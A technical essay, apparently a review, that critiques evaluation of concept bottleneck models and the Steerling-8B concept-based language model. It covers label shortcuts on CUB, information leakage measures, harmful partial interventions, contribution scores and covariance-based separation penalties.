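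The grounding scores should also be compared with a baseline. If the influence were spread evenly over an image, the score would equal the share of the image that the part occupies. A beak that fills 2 percent of a photograph would then score 2 percent, and a model that reached 6 percent would be concentrating on it to some extent. Some of the drop from CUB to Pascal-Part therefore reflects smaller parts, as Alshami and colleagues recognise. The result for birds also depends on the heat map method. With Guided Grad-CAM, more than half of the influence came from the correct part in every model, so the evidence of poor grounding for birds is less clear than the Grad-CAM figures suggest.

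Results on PartImageNet show a separate limit of concept accuracy. The three models that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the final step got 98 percent of the concepts right but only 9 or 10 percent of the classes. Even a classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12 percent class accuracy, because 40 coarse parts cannot distinguish 158 classes. The models that pass graded values reached 71 to 75 percent with about the same concept accuracy, so they must have been using information that the labels do not contain, which is a form of leakage.

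### Where accuracy on bird photographs comes from

To explain the high scores on CUB, Saralajew and colleagues first examined the labels. In the original dataset, one online worker marked which of 312 attributes were visible in each photograph. Most research on concept bottleneck models uses a processed version with 112 attributes, in which a majority vote decides the labels for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels, even if the bird's tail is out of view or a female lacks the male's colours.

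A model that recognises the species can therefore get every concept right from the species' list, without detecting any of the attributes in the image. Saralajew and colleagues compared the species labels with the workers' labels for individual photographs and found that the two matched on only about 82 percent of the image–concept pairs. They argue that a detector relying on what is visible in each image would match the species labels at about the same rate, so accuracies well above that must come from recognising the species.

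The exact threshold is uncertain because the workers made mistakes. If they were wrong at random about one pair in ten, the species labels would match what is really visible in 90 percent of cases. The workers would have to be wrong about 15 percent of the time for this to explain an accuracy of 96 percent. When Saralajew and colleagues checked the labels that workers had marked as most certain, agreement rose only to 84 percent. This suggests that doubtful labels are not the main cause of the disagreement, though a worker can be certain and wrong.

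As a second check, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the species from the workers' labels alone. The best was right 37.5 percent of the time, while published concept bottleneck models usually exceed 70 percent. The labels are noisy and leave out gradations that a network can detect, so the researchers treat the 37.5 percent as a rough reference, not an upper limit. Even so, the listed attributes account for only part of the information the models use to identify the species.

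To find out how the rest of the species information gets in, they varied the network's design and used a probe to measure how well the species could be recovered from the concept values. The size of the image region each value could depend on mattered most. With a standard network, which can use the whole image, the probe identified 72 percent of the species correctly. When each value could depend only on a small patch, this fell to 43 percent, close to what the workers' labels support. Training the concepts and the species prediction together raised the probe's accuracy again and made the concepts less accurate.

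A network restricted to small patches can still use the wrong patch. When trained with the species labels, the restricted models relied on the bird's head for concepts about its body, wings and tail. A head is often enough to identify a species, and the species determines all the labels, so the loss did not penalize the models for ignoring the rest of the bird.

The two studies differ on one design, the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. In CBM-Bench, it had the best grounding on CUB according to Grad-CAM heat maps. In the audit, covering the relevant body part barely changed its concept values. The set-ups were not identical, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on heat maps alone. A visible region can influence a concept without being necessary, because the rest of the bird carries the same information.

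Using context can be reasonable. A birdwatcher who knows the species can correctly infer the colour of a hidden tail, and a model that does the same will usually be right. Problems arise when the concept and the features that usually accompany it do not occur together, or when someone tries to correct the model. Saralajew and colleagues give the example of a person who inspects a beak and changes the value for "curved beak". If the final step has learned to treat that value as evidence for the species, it will use the correction as evidence about the species rather than as information about the beak.

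Steerling-8B is less exposed to the shortcut on CUB because its labels vary between chunks of the same document. A similar risk remains, because the network can draw on earlier chunks and could infer a concept from the document's topic, much as a model on CUB can infer one from the bird's species. In an article on city elections, a concept layer might predict "ranked-choice voting" for a paragraph about turnout because the two subjects often appear together. The guess would lower its score if the paragraph lacked that label but raise it whenever the label was present. Guide Labs prepared tags on individual tokens for steering, and these would allow a test like the one for images, measuring how much of a concept's activation falls on the tokens that express it.

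### What detection certifies

If a concept layer clearly outscores a detector that ignores the text, this shows that it reproduces the labelling procedure on data similar to its training data. A company could use such a model to sort documents by topic, for example, and expect about the same results as from the model that made the labels. For that purpose, it wouldn't matter which words the concept layer relied on, as long as the documents stayed similar to the training data.

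The certificate applies to the average over the library and may not hold for a particular concept. Suppose one concept occurs in 5 percent of chunks and another in one chunk out of 100,000. A detector that always predicts these rates, whatever the text, has about 1,600 times as much loss on the common concept as on the rare one. A detector could therefore learn to find only the common concept and get almost the same score as one that finds both. Anyone who plans to monitor a model for a rare concept, such as a particular kind of dangerous request, needs the precision and the number of missed cases for that concept.

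## Information that the labels do not describe

A good detection score shows that a concept variable carries the information in its label. The variable may also carry other information, which the model's final step can use even though it does not appear in the explanation. This is called leakage. Formally, a variable leaks when it carries more information about the answer, or about another concept, than the concept's true label does.

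### How to measure leakage

The usual measures rest on two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, in bits. A choice between two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(a; y) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once someone knows a. In their tests of concept bottleneck models, Alshami and colleagues used concept-to-label leakage, a measure that Enrico Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025:

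leakage of concept i = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) / H(y) − I(cᵢ; y) / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true label and ĉᵢ is the value the model computes for it. Dividing by H(y) puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common bird species, both with black wings. Its variable for "black wings" is 0.91 for every bird of one species and 0.97 for every bird of the other. Both values round to "present", so concept accuracy is 100 percent. The true label for black wings is the same in every photograph, so it contains no information about the species and I(c; y) = 0. But the species can be determined from the variable's exact value, so I(ĉ; y) = 1 bit. Leakage is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum.

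The harm appears when someone sets the concept's value by hand. Suppose the final step predicts the second species whenever the value is above 0.94, and is right every time. A birdwatcher then confirms from the photographs that the wings are black and sets the value to 1. The model now predicts the second species for every bird and is right half the time, although the birdwatcher entered only true information.

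A better detection measure would not reveal the problem. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2 percent, meaning it nearly always gives a higher value to text with a concept than to text without it. This is much clearer evidence of detection than a loss of 0.002. But the bird model would have a perfect AUC, despite the leak, as long as its value for other birds stayed below 0.91. The leaked information is in the differences among cases that all contain the concept, which AUC does not measure.

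Leakage between concepts is defined similarly, as I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) being greater than I(cᵢ; cⱼ). If the value for "black wings" carries information about the shape of the beak beyond what the wings themselves suggest, a person who corrects that value will also change the information about the beak that the final step uses.

A low average leakage can be misleading. Identifying one of the 200 species in CUB takes about log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits. A leakage of 0.05 is 0.38 bits per concept, which adds up to 43 bits across 112 concepts. That is over five times what is needed, although in practice much of it would overlap. The formula can also miss leakage when a poor detector loses information about its own concept and gains the same amount of other information, because the two cancel out.

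Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a simpler definition that looks at the whole set of concepts:

leakage = max(0, accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true concepts)

In the example, this is 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points. The measure detects leakage that is spread thinly over many concepts, but only if the final step uses it. It also requires a good estimate of how well the true concepts can predict the answer. It doesn't work for a model with a side channel (any route to the answer outside the named concepts), because such a model can legitimately do better than its concepts allow.

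### Why joint training invites leakage

Developers often train the concept layer and the final step together by minimising the sum of the concept loss and the prediction loss. In the bird example, suppose the variable starts at 0.97 for both species. The concept loss is −ln 0.97 = 0.03 per photograph. The final step can only guess, so its loss is ln 2 = 0.69. If the value for one species drops to 0.91, the average concept loss rises to 0.06, but the final step can now separate the species and its loss can fall almost to zero. The sum of the losses falls by about 0.66, so training favours the leak.

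This particular leak no longer lowers the total loss once the weight on the concept loss exceeds about 20. But values of 0.999 and 0.9999 would distinguish the species just as well while adding only about one seventieth as much concept loss. The final step would need very large weights to use such a small difference, and training might never reach them. Weighting the concept loss heavily therefore discourages leakage but does not rule it out.

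With hard concepts, the model rounds each value to 0 or 1 before the final step, so 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1 and this leakage disappears. The final step can then only guess between the species, because its only information is that the wings are black. Rounding doesn't remove every kind of leakage, since a model could still mark an absent concept as present to signal something else. That would lower its concept accuracy, which is easier to notice.

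In independent training, the concept layer learns only from the concept labels, and the final step learns from the true concept labels instead of the layer's output. The prediction loss never affects the concept layer, so training does not reward leakage. The layer's values may still differ between species by accident, perhaps because one has glossier wings, and the formula would count that as leakage. But the final step trained only on zeros and ones, so it could not have learned how to interpret a value like 0.91. If it trained on the layer's output, it could learn to use even accidental differences.

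Madsen and colleagues used teacher forcing partly for the same reason. But a model in use has no labels to substitute, so they phased out this protection over the two stages that produced the finished model, reducing it during mid-training and omitting it from instruction tuning.

The form of the detection loss also allows leakage. Once "ranked-choice voting" has an activation of 0.99 at one token in a chunk, its activations at the other tokens can vary widely with almost no effect on the loss. For instance, they could be higher before a noun than before a verb, which would help the model predict grammar even though the label describes a voting system. None of Steerling-8B's four scores would detect this. However, the unknown concepts and the residual can also carry unlabelled information, which should reduce the pressure on the named variables to carry it.

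Kalampalikis and colleagues limit which concepts can affect which answers. The developer draws a graph of permitted connections, and the network contains no others. In a task on clothing, the answer "T-shirt" depends only on the concept "tops". They report that this reduces leakage without using hard concepts. The permitted connections could still leak information in principle. For example, "tops" also leads to "pullover" and "shirt", so its graded value might encode which of the three garments is shown.

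### Leakage in practice

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the concern to 2021, when Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded concept values can let the final step use information about other concepts or about the answer. They also described hybrid models, which add unlabelled units next to the named concepts. In 2022, Marton Havasi and colleagues proposed a model that predicts hard concepts one after another, so that each can depend on the earlier ones. They also considered side channels for information that the concepts leave out.

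*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2026 conference paper by Antonio Almudévar and colleagues, argues that a loss for predicting a concept makes a variable contain information about that concept but does not keep other information out. The paper proposes an extra penalty that limits the information each variable can carry.

Alshami and colleagues included both that design and Havasi's among the six models in CBM-Bench. The three models with hard concepts had almost no leakage on any of the three datasets. The three with graded values consistently had more, especially on the two datasets whose concepts are coarse parts that many classes share. Hard concepts also corresponded more cleanly to single labels, and the predicted concepts overlapped less with one another.

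Hard concepts reduced accuracy more when the labels gave less information about the answer. On CUB, where the species-level labels already go a long way towards identifying the bird, hard models reached 72 or 73 percent accuracy on the species and graded models 70 to 74 percent. On Pascal-Part, hard models reached 52 to 70 percent and graded models 80 to 83 percent, against 89 percent for a network with no concepts. On PartImageNet, graded models exceeded the 12 percent accuracy that the true concepts support by roughly 60 points, which is leakage by the definition of Kalampalikis and colleagues.

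Alshami and colleagues suggest that the graded models' near-perfect concept accuracy limits how much extra information they can carry. This is not true in general, since the bird example had perfect accuracy and maximum leakage. PartImageNet is a real counterexample. If its 158 classes were equally common, the 40 concepts would need to leak only about 0.18 bits each to identify the class, an average score of 0.025.

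The penalty that Almudévar's group proposed did not prevent this, at least with the settings that Alshami and colleagues used. The model trained with it scored 72 percent on PartImageNet, so a great deal of unlabelled information must have got through. It was also by far the least accurate model at detecting concepts on the other two datasets. These are poor results for a method meant to make each variable represent only its concept, though other settings might do better.

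### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that research has been wrong to treat leakage as simply bad. The argument begins with incomplete concept sets. A set is complete if, once someone knows all the concepts, the input has nothing more to say about the answer:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

A list of animal traits that leaves out scales is incomplete for recognising reptiles, however accurately a model detects the other traits. Labels are expensive, and developers cannot foresee every concept that a future task will need. Methods that generate concepts automatically are usually still less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists are incomplete too.

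Some tasks do have complete concept sets. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a model checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid exactly when all 27 are true, so there is nothing else useful to leak. The researchers had to construct such tasks because it is unclear whether the concepts in existing datasets are complete, or even which of them matter. Half of the ten most widely used datasets are also missing some concept labels. For a language model, which has to predict every word of arbitrary text, a complete list of named concepts is very hard to imagine.

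If a concept set is incomplete, a model without leakage or a side channel has to be less accurate than it could be. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes a category of benign leakage. Each concept's representation should split into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves alone, with two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders together contain everything about the answer that the true concepts leave out.
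- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What concept i adds to the prediction sits in the part that a person can change. (Ĉ₋ᵢ and C₋ᵢ stand for all the other concepts.)

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the answer's error after replacing every concept value with its true label. Under suitable assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. Localisation is harder to train for directly, but the hypothesis is that it tends to follow anyway, because reading a concept from the place where interventions put it is simpler for the network than storing the same information again elsewhere.

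The main experiment used a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model had 500 unlabelled units next to the 22 named ones, leaving ample room for side information. With the added loss, it identified 73.3 percent of the species, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model with no side channel. The two models detected concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.7 and 93.9 percent, and correcting concepts improved the hybrid model's answers. Without the added loss, the large hybrid and some other leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

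Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the weights in the final steps. For each species, the hybrid model's five most heavily weighted units included on average 4.3 of the independent model's top five concepts. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model uses its concepts much as the independent one does, and that anyone who calls it less interpretable should say by what measure. Critics have often not specified a measure, so their claim can't be tested.

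It is fair to ask for a measure, but the overlap in weights does not show how much of a score comes from the named concepts. Five concepts with a weight of 2 each can add 10 to a species' score, while 500 unlabelled units with a weight of 0.1 each can add 50. The top five weights would all belong to named concepts, even though most of the score came from unlabelled units. The hybrid model's extra 26 points of accuracy must come largely from information that the 22 labels do not contain. A birdwatcher who reads the model's concepts gets a useful explanation, but it leaves out much of what produced the answer.

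Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments trained an ordinary network without a concept loss but applied the new loss to 22 arbitrarily chosen units, treating each as if it stood for a concept. The network learned to respond usefully when someone set those units to the true concept values. Without intervention, the units matched their concepts with an AUC of only 81 percent. A model can therefore respond well to corrections even if its own concept values describe the input fairly poorly.

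The defence works best for leakage that goes through a separate channel. A user can see that such a channel exists and measure how much it contributes, and the named variables may still match their labels. When the extra information is inside a named variable, as in the bird example, the user cannot notice it. Espinosa Zarlenga treats both as leakage, but only the second kind makes a label misleading.

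### Corrections that make the answer worse

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the proposed conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. They proved that even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to any desired precision, replacing a predicted concept with its true value can make the error arbitrarily large.

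For example, suppose that the species depends only on whether the wings are black, and that the model misjudges wing colour in a random 10 percent of photographs. An unlabelled unit is on in exactly those photographs. The final step can learn to reverse the wing value whenever the unit is on, and so name every species correctly. If a birdwatcher then corrects the wing value wherever it is wrong, the unit stays on, the final step reverses the corrected value, and accuracy drops from 100 to 90 percent. Both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions hold exactly here, but they constrain only where the information is, not how the final step responds to a combination of values that did not occur in training.

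Verghese and colleagues focused especially on partial corrections, since people rarely check every concept. The earlier loss trains only for the case where every concept is correct. They tested this loss on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, training hybrid models on each set and correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. "Harm" means a higher average error than before any correction.

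| Training | Average harm after correcting everything | Average worst harm along the way | Orders with a harmful stage | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention loss | 0.0198 | not given here | not given here | 77.9% |
| Loss for full correction | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| Both losses | not given here | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

The loss for full correction made the fully corrected model slightly better than the uncorrected one. But in 91.2 percent of the sampled correction orders, the model was at some stage worse than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues then added a loss that penalises any single correction that increases the error. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4 percent and the average worst harm by 93 percent, with almost no change in accuracy.

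The average worst rise in error was small, at 0.0054. The frequency of harmful orders sounds more alarming because an order counts as harmful if the average error rises above its starting value at any stage, by any amount. But an average over many photographs can hide large errors on a few. The new loss also trains on random orders much like those in the test, while a real user would follow some strategy, as Verghese and colleagues acknowledge. Harm was more common when the concepts left more of the answer unexplained, which is also when the case for a side channel is strongest.

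### What the contribution score counts

Steerling-8B has two side channels in the sense used above, the unknown concepts and the residual. The contribution score treats them very differently. For the logit of a given token,

contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Each term is the amount its part adds to the logit. Madsen and colleagues average the result over predictions on validation text. Suppose the known concepts add 0.5 to the logit of "ballot", the unknown concepts add 6 and the residual adds 1. The score is (0.5 + 6) / 7.5 = 0.87, close to Steerling-8B's 0.876, but the known concepts, which have names, account for only 0.5 / 7.5, or 7 percent, of the total.

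Given the published figures, the named concepts could therefore account for almost any share of the combined score. Outsiders can calculate the actual share because the weights are public and the decomposition yields each part separately. An average for the named concepts alone would be far more informative than the combined score.

The training method gives some reason to expect named concepts to carry only a modest share of the information. With teacher forcing, the labels apply to a whole chunk, so the known part is the same at every token in it. It raises the logit of "ballot" by the same amount at each position, so it cannot help the model predict "ballot" after "ranked-choice" but not after "of". That information has to come from the unknown concepts or the residual. The model's own activations can vary from token to token, however, so the finished model may rely on named concepts more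 than this suggests.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets a sample of 50 unknown concepts by looking at the words that each concept's vector promotes most. This is useful, but it means explaining the model after training, which is the practice the design was supposed to replace. A person can name an unknown concept only once the model has formed it, and the name may fit badly.

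The score has another weakness, which would remain even if every concept had a name. A token's probability depends on how its logit compares with those of other tokens, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. The table adds a competing word to the example.

| Token | Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ballot" | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 7.5 |
| "runoff" | 0.2 | 6 | −1 | 5.2 |
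| Difference | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 2.3 |

The contribution score for "ballot" is still 0.87, but the residual supplies 2.0 of the 2.3 points (also 87 percent) by which "ballot" beats "runoff". Parts that cancel each other cause a similar distortion. If the known concepts add 5 and the unknown ones subtract 5, the score counts 10 units of contribution even though their net effect is zero.

A more direct check by Guide Labs makes it unlikely that such an extreme case is typical. Removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. These benchmarks depend on how the model ranks competing answers, so the model would have done much worse if the residual usually decided between them. The named and unknown concepts together are therefore enough for those tasks. Removing the unknown concepts as well would show what the named ones can do alone.

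A developer can also change the score by redesigning the side channels. Without a residual, as in Ismail and colleagues' 2025 design, the score is always 1.0, yet the share of named concepts in the example would be 0.5 / 6.5, or 8 percent. Steerling-8B compresses its 101,196 unknown concepts by building all their vectors from 256 shared vectors, although its hidden state has 4,096 dimensions. Anything outside those 256 directions has to go through the known concepts or the residual. This helps explain why the uncompressed version scored higher in tests on the smaller model.

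The residual also means that Steerling-8B has no bottleneck in the strict sense. When the model runs normally, the residual restores whatever the concepts leave out, so the output layer receives everything the main network computed. The concept layer itemises that information but does not limit it. The model has to rely on the concepts alone only when training randomly removes the residual.

### What happens before the concept layer

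The itemised account begins with the hidden state, so it can show that "ranked-choice voting" had an activation of 0.8 and added 2.0 to the logit of "ballot", but not why the activation was 0.8. Neither the main network nor the small network that computes the activation has to use named concepts in its computation.

The explanation therefore does not cover most of the model. The concept layer has about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters. With the same concept library, that share would be about 89 percent in a model with 10 million parameters and under 1 percent in the largest current models. Madsen and colleagues present the falling percentage as evidence that interpretability adds little overhead at scale, which is true, but it also means that a growing share of the computation happens before the explanation starts.

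Guide Labs offers a partial remedy using a method called integrated gradients. The method replaces each input token with the mask token and moves back to the original in small steps, adding up how much each step changes an output. Because the model was trained on masked tokens throughout, the mask is a reasonable way to represent missing information. Ismail and colleagues applied the method to concept activations as well as logits, so a user can trace the path from words in the prompt to a concept to a word in the output.

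The chain shows which words mattered but not how the network used them. Suppose the word "transfer" strongly affects the activation of "ranked-choice voting". The network may have recognised a passage about vote counting, or it may have memorised a phrase. It may also have predicted "ballot" as the next word first and activated the voting concept as a result, as a bird model can identify the species first and then infer the beak concept from it. The concept would add exactly 2.0 to the logit in each case, but "because the passage is about ranked-choice voting" would be a good explanation of the model's choice only in the first.

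## Separation between concepts

Leakage puts extra information inside a named variable. Information can also turn up in two places at once. If Steerling-8B's unknown concepts repeat what "ranked-choice voting" expresses, a person who switches that concept off leaves a copy of it running. Guide Labs uses the separation score to check for such overlap. But researchers use "separation" for at least four different properties:

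- Zero correlation: two variables have no tendency to rise and fall together, or in opposite directions, along a straight line.
- Statistical independence: knowing one variable tells you nothing at all about the other.
- One variable per concept: each variable responds to a single concept, and each concept has a single variable. "Disentanglement" usually means something close to this.
- Selective control: changing a concept's variable changes that concept in the output and leaves the others alone.

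Independence guarantees zero correlation, but otherwise a model can easily have one of these properties without another. "Ranked-choice voting" and "city elections" often occur in the same text, so if a model has one accurate variable for each, those variables will be correlated, and forcing them to be independent would make at least one of them inaccurate. Selective control also depends on what the rest of the network does with a variable, which the other three properties do not describe.

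### How the independence loss works

The loss takes the known part and the unknown part of the hidden state at every masked token in a batch. Each part is a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model (4,096 in Steerling-8B). For every pairing of an entry i in the known part with an entry j in the unknown part, it computes the covariance Cᵢⱼ, which is positive if the two tend to be above their averages together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. With n masked tokens,

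independence loss = (n − 1) × average of Cᵢⱼ² over all d² pairs

Madsen and colleagues write this as an equivalent matrix formula. They took the idea from *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which uses a covariance penalty in a model of gene activity. In that model, the known concepts include cell type and drug treatment, and the unknown part holds everything else about the cell.

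The loss compares two sums, so it does not measure whether individual concepts within the known part, such as "ranked-choice voting" and "city elections", are separate from each other. Madsen and colleagues argue that their design avoids superposition, the packing of more directions into a network than it has dimensions, because every concept has its own vector. This does spare researchers the work of finding the vectors, but 33,732 vectors cannot all be at right angles in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many of them must overlap.

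### Why Guide Labs chose a linear test

Covariance detects only straight-line relationships. Madsen and colleagues chose it deliberately, because the concept layer adds its parts together and the output layer is linear. If every Cᵢⱼ is zero, the known and unknown contributions to any token's logit are uncorrelated, and so

variance of (known + unknown) = variance of known + variance of unknown

It then makes sense to say that known concepts account for, say, 30 percent of the variation in what the concept layer adds to the logit of "ballot". For that purpose a linear test is enough. (The breakdown of a single logit is exact whether or not the parts are correlated.)

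Madsen and colleagues go further and conclude that the two pathways then "do not encode overlapping information", but that doesn't follow. Suppose that k measures the opinion in a product review and is −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or 1 (positive) with equal probability. In Steerling-8B, two known concepts with opposite vectors could produce such a scale. Suppose the unknown part also contains u = k², which is 1 for positive and negative reviews and 0 for neutral ones.

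| k | u = k² | k × u |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average: 0 | Average: 2/3 | Average: 0 |

The covariance is the average of k × u minus the product of the two averages, or 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0. The penalty therefore doesn't detect any dependence, even though k completely determines u, and u supplies 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify k. If someone edits a positive review by setting k to 0, u stays at 1 and keeps promoting words that express strong opinions. A linear output layer doesn't prevent this, because it adds both contributions.

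### A case where the linear penalty failed

Gene data provide a realistic version of the problem. In *When Covariance Is Not Enough*, Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026) simulated 240,000 cells from 150 donors and trained the cell model of Andersson and colleagues on cells from 130 of the donors. The known concepts included the tissue a cell came from, and the unknown part had to carry the donor's individual traits. The researchers then took cells from the other 20 donors, switched the tissue to ileum (the last part of the small intestine) and compared the edited cells with the same donor's actual ileum cells. They measured error as the distance between the two, divided by the distance between ileum cells in general and that donor's ileum cells. A value below 1 means the edit captured something specific to the donor.

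In one simulation, tissue shifted gene activity by the same amount in every donor. In the other, each donor had their own pattern of activity across 150 genes, and that pattern was three times as strong in the ileum. The patterns averaged to zero across donors, so tissue had no covariance with gene activity even though it changed how much that activity varied.

| What the tissue changes | Penalty | Error at strength 0.5 | At 1 | At 5 |
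|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Covariance | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spread | Covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Spread | Kernel | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Spread | Both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

The kernel penalty measures whether cells with similar known parts also tend to have similar unknown parts, so it can detect nonlinear relationships. Combining it with the covariance penalty at moderate strength made the edits work. At strength 5, the combination failed in both simulations, producing large edits that did not resemble real cells.

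Traeuble and colleagues designed the second simulation so that a covariance penalty would miss the dependence, so its failure there was expected. Their test on patients with inflammatory bowel disease is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. For one type of stem cell from the rectum, the covariance penalty gave errors of 0.95 and 0.96 at two strengths, and adding the kernel penalty reduced the error to 0.41. Even the error of 0.95 makes the covariance penalty look better than it was, because the edited cells had barely moved from where they started. These results come from a single cell type, with one run per setting.

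The cell model turns its concepts into gene activity through several non-linear layers, so the result doesn't directly apply to Steerling-8B's linear output layer. The result is more relevant to steering, because a concept vector added inside the main network passes through non-linear layers before it reaches the concept layer. Guide Labs' argument for a linear test does not cover those layers.

### How to read the size of the score

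Suppose every number in the unknown part were halved. Each covariance would also halve, and its square would fall to a quarter. Steerling-8B's score would drop from 1.546 to about 0.39, but the unknown part would still encode the same information. The hidden state wouldn't change either, because the residual would make up the missing half. Shrinking the numbers by even 10 percent would lower the score by 19 percent.

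Andersson and colleagues recognised that a covariance penalty could drive the unknown factors towards zero. To prevent this, they rely partly on a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. But a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, however small, so something else in training has to keep the factors from shrinking.

In Steerling-8B, the reconstruction loss does most of this work, because an unknown part at half size misses half of its target (whatever the labelled concepts leave out). Some shrinkage can still pay off. If the unknown part copies its target at a scale s, the two losses add up to

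(1 − s)² × T + s² × I

where T is the average squared length of the target and I is the independence loss at full size. The sum is smallest at s = T / (T + I). With T = 15 and I = 1.5, for example, the best scale is 0.91, which lowers the separation score by 17 percent without separating anything. If T is in the thousands, the effect is negligible. Correlations would avoid the problem altogether, because they divide each covariance by the spread of the two entries. Madsen and colleagues call their penalty normalised, but the normalisation is for the number of tokens and dimensions, not for the size of the representations.

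A score of zero isn't a realistic target either, because two unrelated variables almost never have a covariance of exactly zero in a finite sample. The expected square of their covariance is the product of their variances divided by n − 1. The loss multiplies the squared covariance by n − 1, so two unrelated representations score about the average product of their variances. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether 1.546 is a lot of overlap or none. When there is real covariance, the score also grows with the number of masked tokens in the batch, so comparisons require batches of the same size.

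Comparing models of different width is harder still. In the worst case, the unknown part is an exact copy of the known part. If every entry has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the other entries in its own part, it has a covariance of 1 with its copy and 0 with every other entry, so only d of the d² covariances are nonzero. Their average square is 1/d, and the score is about (n − 1)/d when n is large. A model 12 times as wide would therefore get a score 12 times better, although both models duplicate everything. If the entries within each part all rose and fell together instead, every covariance would be 1 and width would make no difference. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

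This complicates Guide Labs' finding that larger models separate known and unknown concepts more cleanly. The models available for its scaling study ranged in width from 320 to 3,840, a factor of 12, while the finished diffusion models' separation scores ranged from about 5 to 20, a factor of four. Dilution by width could therefore account for all of the improvement, though there is no evidence that it does. Researchers could check by pairing each token's known part with the unknown part of a randomly chosen other token and recomputing the score. This shuffled score would be the model's baseline, the score it would get if the two parts were unrelated. Researchers could then report how far models of every width score above their own baselines, preferably using correlations.

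### What happened in the 8B run

Steerling-8B's separation score rose sharply late in pretraining, from near zero to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy masking and reduced use of labels, but the scale of the representations may also have contributed. Unrelated representations score about the product of their variances, so a score near zero means that at least one representation varied very little. Some of the later rise could therefore reflect larger variances rather than more overlap.

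The developers say that the effect was not visible in their small-scale trials, but those trials were poorly suited to revealing it. The trials lasted at most 30 billion tokens, compared with 1.2 trillion in the full run, and the developers tracked only two interpretability scores in them, contribution and label agreement.

For mid-training, Guide Labs replaced the penalty with two terms, each at half the original weight. One penalizes correlation between the known and unknown parts, and the other penalizes correlation between the known part and the residual. Guide Labs added the second term because the original penalty no longer constrained the residual once the model relied only on its own predictions. The separation score fell from 1.907 at the end of pretraining to 1.546, and Madsen and colleagues credit the new penalty for the drop.

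The evidence for that is weak. Mid-training also changed the masking, the data, the learning rate, the dropping of the residual and the number of concepts active at once. In the small models, the final phase of training reduced the separation score by a factor of 3 to 10, and that phase also lowered the learning rate and limited the number of active concepts. It stopped using labelled concepts too, one of the changes that Madsen and colleagues blame for the rise in the large run. The weight on the term for the known and unknown parts, the only term the score measures, had also just been halved. A 19 percent improvement after so many changes is little evidence for the effect of any one of them, and the score was still well above its level for most of pretraining.

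The score rose again during instruction tuning, even though the same two-term penalty still applied. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that concepts appear differently in conversations than in ordinary documents. Whatever the cause, the rise shows that having a loss for a property does not guarantee a good score on it.

### An older lesson about independence

In the late 2010s, a popular approach to disentanglement was to train a network on unlabelled images and penalise any dependence between its internal variables. Researchers hoped that one variable would come to represent size, another colour, and so on. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this approach cannot work in general.

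The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with two variables. Suppose that size and colour are independent and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. Now define

a = (size + colour) / √2 and b = (size − colour) / √2

The variables a and b are also independent, with the same distributions as before, but each one mixes size and colour. They could have produced any set of images just as well as size and colour could. A method given only the images therefore cannot tell which pair is correct, no matter how many images it gets. The theorem extends this to any number of independent variables above one, and to distributions other than the normal.

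*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same group, concludes that a method needs labels or built-in assumptions that happen to suit the data. The theorem does not rule out that real data may have enough structure to favour the right answer in practice. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) notes that independence is a property of the representation alone, whereas disentanglement also concerns how the representation relates to the data.

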